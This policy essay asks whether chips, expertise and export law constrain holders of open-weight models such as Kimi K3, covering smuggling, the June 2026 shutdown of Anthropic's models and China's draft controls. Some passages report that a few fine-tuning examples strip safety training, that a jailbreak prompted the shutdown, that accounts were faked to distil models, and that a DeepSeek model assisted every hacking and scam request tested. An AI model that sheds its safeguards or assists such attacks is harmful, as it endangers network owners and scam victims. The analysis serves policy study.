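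These requirements are for running K3 at a useful speed. For each word it writes, K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, or 52 gigabytes of weights, but the selection changes each time. Someone could keep the weights on a solid-state drive and load only those used for each word. At 10 gigabytes a second, that takes about five seconds a word, or nearly an hour and a half for a thousand-word answer. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory and no AI chips might manage seven words a second at best. A person willing to wait could use either machine to answer a single question, though neither would be much use to a company with customers.

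### Which harms need many copies?

One copy of a model running on 20 chips needs about 25 kilowatts, if each chip draws as much power as those in the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe. That is about as much as eight electric kettles, so no inspector could find the copy from its electricity use. Ten thousand copies would need 200,000 chips and 250 megawatts, too much to hide in an office. Each copy can work on many requests at once, so ten thousand copies could serve far more than ten thousand people.

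A group that wants help with one biological or chemical weapon may need only a single copy of the model. It might ask a few thousand questions over several months, which even a slow machine could answer. A lack of materials or laboratory skill may still stop the group, but a shortage of chips probably won't. One act of sabotage, or a break-in at one company, would probably also need little computing power.

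Large-scale computer crime takes much more computing. At AISI's $46 per attempt, an attacker who succeeds one time in ten would spend about $1,000 on the 22 attempts needed for a good chance of getting into one network. Doing this to 100,000 networks would take 2.2 million attempts and cost about $100 million. A gang that earns more than $1,000 per victim could pay for this out of its profits, so the price would not stop it for long. But a gang that could get only 20 chips would have to choose its victims and attack them slowly, which would give everyone else time to repair their systems.

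Other uses need a lot of computing power from the start. A country that wants AI in its offices, factories and armed forces has to answer millions of requests at once. A laboratory that wants AI to do its research has to run many copies for long periods and also needs chips for their experiments.

### What can chip controls still do?

Moonshot had K3's weights before anyone else and engineers who knew the model well, but it still had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of the launch. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks K3 narrowed China's gap in ability from months to weeks. But he expects Moonshot to need billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy to serve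 millions of users, and thinks that denying Chinese companies good hardware makes it harder for them to serve the world. This is strong evidence that chips limit use even when the weights are free, though a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips.

A shortage of chips also limits how long a model can reason about each problem. Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, it might be possible to run that much inference only on clusters large enough that governments can already monitor them. Export controls would then affect the model's most dangerous use but not everyday use.

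Fine-tuning can take very few chips or hundreds, depending on the method. The usual method for changing every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for the direction in which to change it, and twelve for a more precise copy and running averages. K3 would need 44.8 terabytes, which would take at least 560 H100s to hold. But a holder can freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model. Removing refusals takes even less effort. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undermine the safety training of an OpenAI model. Chip controls could make it hard to teach K3 a large new subject, but they could not make it hard to remove its refusals.

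Chip controls have the most effect on training a successor model, which takes thousands of chips, and many more for the experiments beforehand. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that compute still matters as models become more efficient, because the country with the most of it can train better models, run them more widely and test more ideas. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. Egan expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took effect. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and on Epoch AI's measure the open-weight lag has since grown from three months to four, a very small change in the direction she expected.

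These limits apply mainly to holders in countries that the controls cover. A criminal group in Europe can legally buy or rent 20 chips. Renting them would cost $1,440 a day, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. The cloud company might notice something odd about the customer, but the export rules were not designed to stop such a customer.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips

Even in China, smuggling weakens the controls on chips. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that in early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. In the largest alleged scheme in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, a Bangkok company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for data centres in Thailand, but the servers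 went straight to China. To deceive inspectors, the smugglers allegedly moved labels from the real servers onto dummies.

Much smaller shipments matter when the aim is only to run a model. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August with smuggling 74 servers. If each server held eight chips, the total was 592, enough to run nine copies of K3 at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. American law doesn't bind sellers inside China, where public records show universities and research institutes buying restricted chips as recently as last month.

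Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reports that American officials think China has smuggled in more than 115,000. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) gives a much wider estimate from Epoch AI for the number that had arrived by the end of 2025. American officials have also allowed many chips in, according to licensing data from a congressional committee for the six months to May 2026, cited in Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

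| Chips in China, or approved for Chinese companies | Number | Copies of K3 they could run, at 64 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, in the view of US officials (Engadget) | More than 115,000 | More than 1,800 |
| Advanced Nvidia chips by the end of 2025, estimated by Epoch AI (The Blaze) | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 4,500 to 25,000 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that the US government approved, December 2025 to May 2026 (Business Standard) | Nearly 900,000 | About 14,000 |

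The numbers in the last column are rough, because chips differ in memory and their owners also use them for many other things. Approved chips may also not be delivered. But by the officials' figure, the government approved several times as many chips in six months as smugglers are known to have moved. Any shortage in China therefore depends on licensing decisions as well as catching smugglers.

Renting chips was often a legal way around the controls. The rules restricted where a company shipped a chip but did not cover who used it remotely. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.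 In November 2026 the American government added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and it has also moved to stop remote access. The Standard reports that the new restrictions have largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer chips. The restrictions are too recent for their effect to show up in those laboratories' models.

Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because the provider can cut off a customer at any time. A government that discovers a smuggled server in China can do almost nothing about it.

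China's own chips may weaken the controls for longer. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Chinese makers had 41 per cent of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share has fallen from roughly 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Market shares don't show how much computing the chips can do, but Chinese chips are already good enough to hold weights. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory (*StrataCL*, 2026), so eleven of them could hold K3's 1.4 terabytes, and the 384 in one of Huawei's large systems could hold about 34 copies before counting working memory. 张 notes that Huawei announced support for K3 on the day its weights came out.

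Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's best hardware. Huawei has brought its next chip forward to early 2027, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. If the DeepSeek model arrives on time and performs well, it will be better evidence about the controls than any estimate of smuggling.

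### How fast do the costs fall?

The cost of AI is falling quickly, but estimates of the speed vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gomes cites Stanford University's finding that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. He also cites Epoch AI, which found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold depending on the test and the score.

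| What falls | By how much a year |
|---|---|
| Price of answers at GPT-3.5's level (Stanford) | About 19-fold |
| Price of reaching a set score on a test (Epoch AI) | 9- to 900-fold, and about 40-fold for middling scores |
| Computation to train a language model of fixed performance (RAND) | About 2.8-fold |
| Computation to train a model of fixed ability (range cited by Barnett) | 3- to 60-fold |
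| Cost of the hardware (Stanford) | About 1.4-fold |

The first two rows are prices charged to customers. These include the seller's profit, so they can fall in a price war without any technical progress. They also fall when a company replaces a large model with a smaller one that does equally well on the test. Over the period of Stanford's comparison, cheaper hardware alone would have only about halved the price. The rest of the fall, a factor of about 140, must have come from smaller models, better software and thinner profits.

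Someone who holds the weights of one model gets only part of this benefit. K3 will still have 2.8 trillion parameters in five years. If hardware becomes 30 per cent cheaper every year, a machine that costs $1 million today will cost about $170,000 then. Better software will help further, and people can compress the weights. Raymond notes that users posted compressed versions soon after the release. At 2 bits per parameter, the weights would need nine H100s, but compressing them that far usually makes the model's answers worse.

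The larger savings come from switching to a newer, smaller model. Researchers often describe a language model's error with a formula such as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. A developer can make a model smaller and compensate by training it on more text. In a widely used version of the formula, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If the two fractions start out equal, halving the number of parameters requires about three times as much text to keep the error the same. That makes training more expensive, but everyone who runs the model afterwards needs half as much memory.

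Distillation and better training data can make small models stronger still, and reasoning for longer can close some of the gap with larger models. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, which includes small versions that people can run on their own machines. However, small models have less room for rare facts and may lose them while still doing well on reasoning tests. Someone seeking help with an unusual weapon could need those facts.

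### Will powerful AI become cheap for everyone?

A common argument for pessimism combines these falling costs with copying. Pilz and colleagues describe how, as costs fall, a dangerous ability spreads from the richest developers to ordinary companies. Each company that trains such a model is another target for thieves, or may publish the weights itself, so the ability eventually reaches people who could never have trained the model. Export controls and secrecy can delay this spread, which gives governments more time to prepare, but can't prevent it.

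Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but most people had no computer fast enough to use it comfortably until about 1990. K3 may be in the same position now, because few can afford the hardware to run it even though anyone can have the file.

The argument's conclusion seems right in the long run, but how long that takes depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose that training a model with the dangerous ability costs $1 billion today. If the cost falls 3-fold each year, it will reach about $1.4 million in six years. At 60-fold, the top of Barnett's range, it will get there in under two years. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would take sixteen. A six-month delay would be very valuable at the 60-fold rate, provided that governments use the time, but of little use at the 1.5-fold rate.

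The argument also depends on better methods reaching everybody, but many of them come from a few companies that now publish less. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important improvements help by different amounts at small and large scales. A company with few chips may get much less from them than the leaders do, so costs for small developers may fall more slowly than average. Open releases partly offset this by giving everyone models built with those methods.

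Someone who can copy a model needs it to be cheap to run, and the falling cost of training matters to them only indirectly. For a criminal group, a running cost of $1 million may already be low enough.

### What the copier doesn't know

Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal little about how to build the next model. Only the developer has the training data, the software that kept thousands of chips working together, a record of which experiments failed, and people who remember why they failed. Scher thinks there are probably thousands or tens of thousands of people relevant to frontier research. A government can try to hire these people, but a thief can't copy them along with the weights.

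An open release may include some of this knowledge. Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and three of the software tools it had used to train the model. Someone who secretly stole a closed model's weights would get no such help, and could not rely on strangers to compress the model, adapt it to new chips or fix its faults, as users of open models can.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that changes to the model's design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, the company's model from a year earlier. Someone who had K2's weights and knew only K2's methods would therefore need about 2.5 times as much compute to train a model like K3. This is the developer's own figure, but it is close to the yearly improvement that RAND found. Not knowing the newer methods matters more during a chip shortage, because the holder can't simply use more chips instead.

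### How fast does a stolen model lose its value?

The score of OpenAI's best model on CAISI's scale rose by about 460 points in eight months. If a thief steals the best model on the day it comes out and the frontier keeps moving at that pace, the stolen model will soon fall behind. Of the tasks it solves half the time, the newest model will solve roughly 78 per cent after four months, 93 per cent after eight and 98 per cent after a year.

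The holder's advantage may disappear sooner than the calculation suggests, because open models that anyone can download currently catch up with closed ones in about four months. A state that spends years planning a theft may therefore get only a few months of exclusive use, plus however long the developer would have kept the model to itself.

### A model that does research

A stolen model that can do AI research might supply some of the missing expertise, as in Banerjee's example. K3's developer, Moonshot, says an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in K3's development. This work involves rewriting the small programs that run on the chips to make them faster. Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours each on a set of such tasks, using an Nvidia H200 and a chip from another maker. K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and much better than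 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two broader tests give similar results. PostTrainBench measures how well a model can improve another model through further training. Moonshot AI reports a score of 36.6 for K3, compared with 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On MLS-Bench-Lite, another set of machine-learning research tasks, K3 scored 48.3, Fable 5 scored 49.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2. By these measures, a person who downloads K3 gets a research assistant nearly as good as those the leading American laboratories sell.

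This evidence is limited because Moonshot chose the tests and ran K3 itself, and developers' own tests have made open models look better than they were before. Making a program faster is also unusually easy research to automate, because a computer can check each attempt within minutes. Deciding which new idea deserves a month on ten thousand chips is harder to automate, because no quick score shows whether the choice was right. Scher expects AI to do a much larger share of research within several years, but humans remain important to the work for now.

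A simple formula helps to show what automation would change. Suppose that the speed of research depends on skilled labour *L* and on chips for experiments *C*:

*R* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

If both are 1 for the leading developer and *a* is one half, a follower with a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the chips does research at a tenth of the speed. If a stolen model does the work of all the researchers the follower lacks, the follower's *L* rises to 1 and its speed more than triples, to 0.32. This would make the secrecy of research methods a much less useful barrier.

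But the artificial researchers also need chips. If AI does nearly all the research everywhere, *L* also depends on how many copies each developer can run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips has a tenth of the artificial researchers and a tenth of the experiments, which brings its speed back to 0.1, whatever *a* is. The leader will probably also have a newer model. In this case, automation replaces a shortage of expertise with a shortage of chips, so chip controls become more important after a theft than before it.

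The formula does not account for research that could reduce the need for chips. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve training methods through inference alone. About half of the innovations Scher discusses used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, so a follower could look for similar ones without a large cluster. Each success would let it do more with the chips it has. Scher notes that how much chips limit frontier research is not publicly known.

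K3's release makes it possible to test whether know-how and chips still limit someone who holds the weights. A laboratory with a few hundred chips and no experience at the frontier could try to improve K3 by having it do most of the research. If the laboratory kept pace with Moonshot's next release, know-how and chips would both be weaker barriers than they now appear. If K3 produced plenty of ideas but the laboratory lacked the chips to test them, chip controls would still limit what someone could build from a copied model.

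## Can export law control the finished model itself?

Chip controls affect a copied model only through the machines that run it. A government can also try to control the weights directly, by requiring a licence before anyone sends them abroad. The United States adopted such a rule in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. Between those dates, the United States cut off most of the world from two models whose weights had not moved.

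### From chips to weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on technology with both civil and military uses. Until 2025 its AI controls covered chips and the equipment and software for making them. A company that could not sell an advanced chip to a customer in Shanghai could generally still send that customer a finished model.

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor the best open models, collect evidence of danger and be ready to act if the danger grew, but not to restrict open weights yet. That was reasonable while Meta published many of the leading open models, because an American law could have bound Meta. By mid-2026 the leading publishers were Chinese, so if the US government had waited for clear evidence, it could no longer act on it through domestic law alone.

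The Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, in its last days. Most of the rule concerned chips. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Nineteen low-risk destinations could buy chips almost freely, 25 embargoed ones, including China, could buy practically none, and all other countries could buy up to a limit.

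The rule also created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, which BIS would have refused by default except for a short list of allies. The requirement also covered weights trained in other countries in data centres built around American AI chips.

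4E091, the control on finished models, also restricted who could rent chips to train one. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that BIS presumed some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to an unlicensed export of 4E091 weights.

### Why the rule left published weights alone

4E091 did not apply to published weights. A developer might have needed a licence to send its model to one company in Brazil, but it did not need one to post an equally good model for the whole world.

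American export rules generally exclude information that is already public, which is one reason they did not cover open models. Just Security also points to the political backlash against SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that covered open models and that the governor vetoed.

The exemption left developers free to release weights publicly, and a licence requirement doesn't stop thieves. The rule could have stopped a developer from deliberately sending closed weights somewhere the government distrusted, such as a new data centre abroad. That would have had some security value, because every additional site gives thieves another target.

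Even without the exemption, the rule would not have covered today's best open models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A fixed threshold also lets through better models every year, because the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have taken only about 2 × 10^25 by August 2026.

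On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but it left the text in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule and should have been submitted to Congress. BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

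### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, BIS sent Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models, which had been released only days before. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the government cited a possible jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, in this case those against hacking. Lawfare calls the order the first time the United States applied export controls to a model rather than to chips, since nobody had ever enforced 4E091.

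Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with added safeguards, but Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later that month.

The order took effect almost at once because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. This is good evidence that governments can control a model while its weights remain on the developer's servers. The same letter to Moonshot would have achieved nothing after 27 July, when anyone could download Kimi K3.

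It is also evidence that export controls may work very crudely. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country that produces a model can withdraw it within days. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that such a power to cut off access would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

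If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationalities, it could have cut off only the people the letter covered, which might have prevented much of this damage. A developer can use structured access to shut out a particular group only if it knows which customers belong to that group.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That advice was about cloud computing, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a hosted model, because its users never receive the weights.

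One argument for the letter is that an answer can contain technology that the government controls, such as the design of a weapon part. But that would justify controlling only those answers, and the letter covered harmless requests too, such as one for a cake recipe. The letter also reportedly relied on controls against foreign military intelligence, which depend on who will use an item and for what. Those controls could naturally apply to a Chinese spy agency, but they are a poor basis for restricting every foreigner in the world.

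The best argument for treating hosted use as an export is that a spy agency that can put unlimited questions to a model gets much of what the weights would give it, so a law that covers only the weights misses most of the danger. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't show that the existing law already covers hosted use. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control the remote use of chips. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law for this, and Congress has not passed the bill. The June letter had, if anything, a weaker legal basis, since it applied to a model and not to controlled chips.

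The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules for when to use it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Once Fable came back, most of the commercial reason to challenge the letter in court disappeared.

### Back to chips

In November 2026 the government replaced the Diffusion Rule with a rule on the remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in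 China, wherever the company itself is.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so a Chinese customer can rent about 750 H100s before the rule applies. That many chips is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run 37 copies of K3 at the minimum of 20 chips each, or 11 at the 64 Moonshot recommends. WilmerHale calls the threshold low, and it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed in a single order without a licence. Even so, a Chinese company can still run a model on rented chips, though the rule limits how widely it can use the model.

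The rule may also affect some hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule covers remote access used to train models for these companies or to supply models to them. It might therefore apply to an American developer that serves Chinese customers from a large data centre in Malaysia, but probably not to one that serves them from Virginia, because those chips were never exported.

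Companies are still adjusting in December 2026. Data centres that already rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers have until mid-February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until January. There may also be a dispute over whether past renting was legal. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS now maintains its 2023 rules already prohibited much of it, although many companies had understood it to be legal.

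### Customers with an address in Singapore

A developer that wants to keep Chinese companies out may still not know who its customers are. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list restricts what the Pentagon buys and did not stop AI companies from selling to the subsidiaries.

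The companies have set their own rules, which differ. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms, and excludes mainland China and Hong Kong. Anthropic also restricts access in both places. In June it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Anthropic's models, in nearly 29 million exchanges. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so limits on individual accounts would not have done much to expose the activity.

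The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade. Its Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the market from 1992 to 2024, found that sellers systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid any one country's restrictions. For example, when export controls restricted the Israeli seller QuaDream, it reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. The Council recommends making resellers and business customers disclose their real owners, tracking the people who run restricted companies, and getting allies to adopt the same rules.

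The comparison works well for hosted models, where the developer can close an account as soon as it learns who is behind it. It is much less useful for open models, because ownership checks are pointless if customers can download the model without opening an account.

### China's own proposal

Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, so the Chinese government is in the best position to restrict them. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report from July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release.

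On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights and private technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety.

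No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test, which uses the same figure as 4E091. Four meet the second, including K3, but none of them is from DeepSeek or Z.ai. A developer could avoid the second test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The third test is vague, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. It may also come too late, since outsiders usually rank a model after its release, when people may already have the weights.

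China's draft rules exclude technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that use through apps, websites and other online services would also be excluded. However, installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). China would therefore control the movement of weights but not hosted use, which is nearly the opposite of what the June letter did.

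| Measure | Sending weights abroad | Publishing new weights | Foreign use of a hosted model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licence for closed models above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Not covered | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
| Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Did not arise | Licence | Fable back since 1 July |
| American rule on remote use of chips, November 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Perhaps, if the chips are overseas | In force |
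| China's draft, October 2026 | Licence for models that meet a test | Automatic licence | Exempt | Comments closed on 15 November |

The draft would not stop open releases as it stands. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, so a company can go ahead with an export once it has registered it. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so this is the government's own account. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

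Registration is already compulsory and remains so until the final list takes effect. The ministry therefore learns of an export before it happens, which a government needs if it ever wants to stop a release. Officially, the controls exist because the ministry fears that terrorists or criminals could get AI that writes malicious code. But ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property. If so, officials might block a fairly harmless model because it is valuable and approve a dangerous one because nobody would pay for it.

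A downloaded Chinese model is safer for foreign users than a hosted American one in one respect, because neither government can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models partly for this reason, but warn that relying on them carries more political risk than people assume. A business that has downloaded K3 can keep it, but access to the next version may depend on a licence from Beijing.

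### Where can export law still act after publication?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Just Security is more doubtful. It accepts that controls can buy time but considers them unlikely to succeed against technology that spreads through open releases and the communities that adapt them.

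A downloaded model still needs hardware to run on, and this can create a chokepoint. Most businesses can't afford a machine that runs K3 at a useful speed, so they use it through a company that hosts it. Z.ai, for instance, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. Large hosts are far fewer than users, and they have offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose. An order to stop hosting a model would quickly remove it from many ordinary products, but it wouldn't affect a criminal group with its own server or a host in a country that ignored the order.

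Governments can also target the developer, which needs chips, money and customers to make its next model. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, with possible sanctions, after speculation that Moonshot had distilled American models. By September, according to Lawfare, the administration was reportedly considering imposing sanctions, making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, or putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require licences for what the company buys from American suppliers.

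All of these could slow Moonshot's next model or shrink its market, but none would affect a copy of K3 that someone has already downloaded. Like a chip shortage, they might even encourage Moonshot to publish more, because it would have fewer paying customers to lose.

### What could a ban on open releases reach?

A government could go further and ban open models altogether. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on who the ban applies to. A ban on publishing would apply to developers in the country that passes it, while a ban on imports, like the one in Senator Josh Hawley's bill to end trade in AI models with China, would apply to American users and hosts.

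Publishers are the easiest for the law to reach, because a large developer can't easily hide a public release. Users are much harder to reach. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. Such cases are common. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the basis of roughly 40 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face.

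If the government listed banned models by digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, an evader could get around the list in seconds, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Inspectors could probably recognise a lightly modified copy by comparing the weights directly, but they would need access to the file, and the people they most want to catch would keep it on a private machine. A site in another country could also keep offering the original.

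The Atlantic Council concludes that the law should punish people for what they do with a model, not for possessing software. This is sensible for fraud, where prosecutors can often act before the losses become enormous. It is less reassuring against a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members, or a weapon that could kill thousands of people before anyone is arrested.

### Are weights speech?

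The US First Amendment restricts laws against publishing, and it may protect model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

In lawsuits over the encryption controls of the 1990s, some judges treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. That reasoning fits weights less well, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them as an argument. But researchers do publish weights to share results, and a model's main product is text. Courts might also accept that weights are partly speech and still allow a rule aimed at what a model can do, just as a city may limit the volume of a concert regardless of the songs.

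A rule that makes developers get permission before publishing is especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because American courts distrust restrictions imposed before anyone has spoken. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and justify any refusal, and that a judge review the decision promptly. A licensing law for weights could include all of these safeguards, but an unpublished letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be a very poor template for it.

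An import ban raises a further problem because Americans have some First Amendment right to receive what foreigners publish, even though Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights in China. In another case from 1965, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to make a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

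### Do bans push users to less governed models?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that users will switch to models with weaker safeguards. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open-source AI has let China gain ground, and notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the letter to Anthropic. The concern about safeguards has some basis. CNAS (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

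Z.ai must have finished GLM-5.2 before the letter went out, so the model's timing is weaker evidence of the shutdown's effects than it seems, though the shutdown was very good publicity for it. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. But Chinese models are also cheap, and their share had been growing for at least a year. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable in June would provide better evidence. If many of them switched to Chinese models and kept using them after 1 July, the shutdown probably caused a lasting change.

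The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of ban. It is right about a ban on American developers publishing weights, because someone who wants an open model will probably choose a Chinese one instead. But if Americans may not use Chinese open models, many will switch to American services that check their customers and refuse dangerous requests. The objection to that ban is its cost. In a July letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies called it a "tax on intelligence". Nearly half the founders in a Y Combinator survey used open models in their products. Nvidia, Dell and other large companies signed a second letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights with the open-source software that runs most of the internet.

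Few people on either side defend a complete ban on open models. Anthropic, whose business open models threaten, wrote in July that it had never advocated one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It is harder to decide whether to ban the few that do have dangerous capabilities.

### Stopping the next release

A ban can't recall K3, but it could still stop the publication of its successor, which matters more to many actors. Someone who wants to break into well-defended networks needs a better model than K3, and will have to wait if nobody publishes one.

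How long they wait depends on the best publisher outside the ban. Let *L*₁ be the lag of the best open developer, and *L*₂ the lag of the best one that the ban doesn't bind. The ban then delays the next open model by

*L*₂ − *L*₁

A ban causes no delay if the best developer of open models is outside it. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models at its release and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. If these gaps are typical, a Chinese ban would delay the next good open model by about 80 days, the difference between the two, and an American ban would not delay it.

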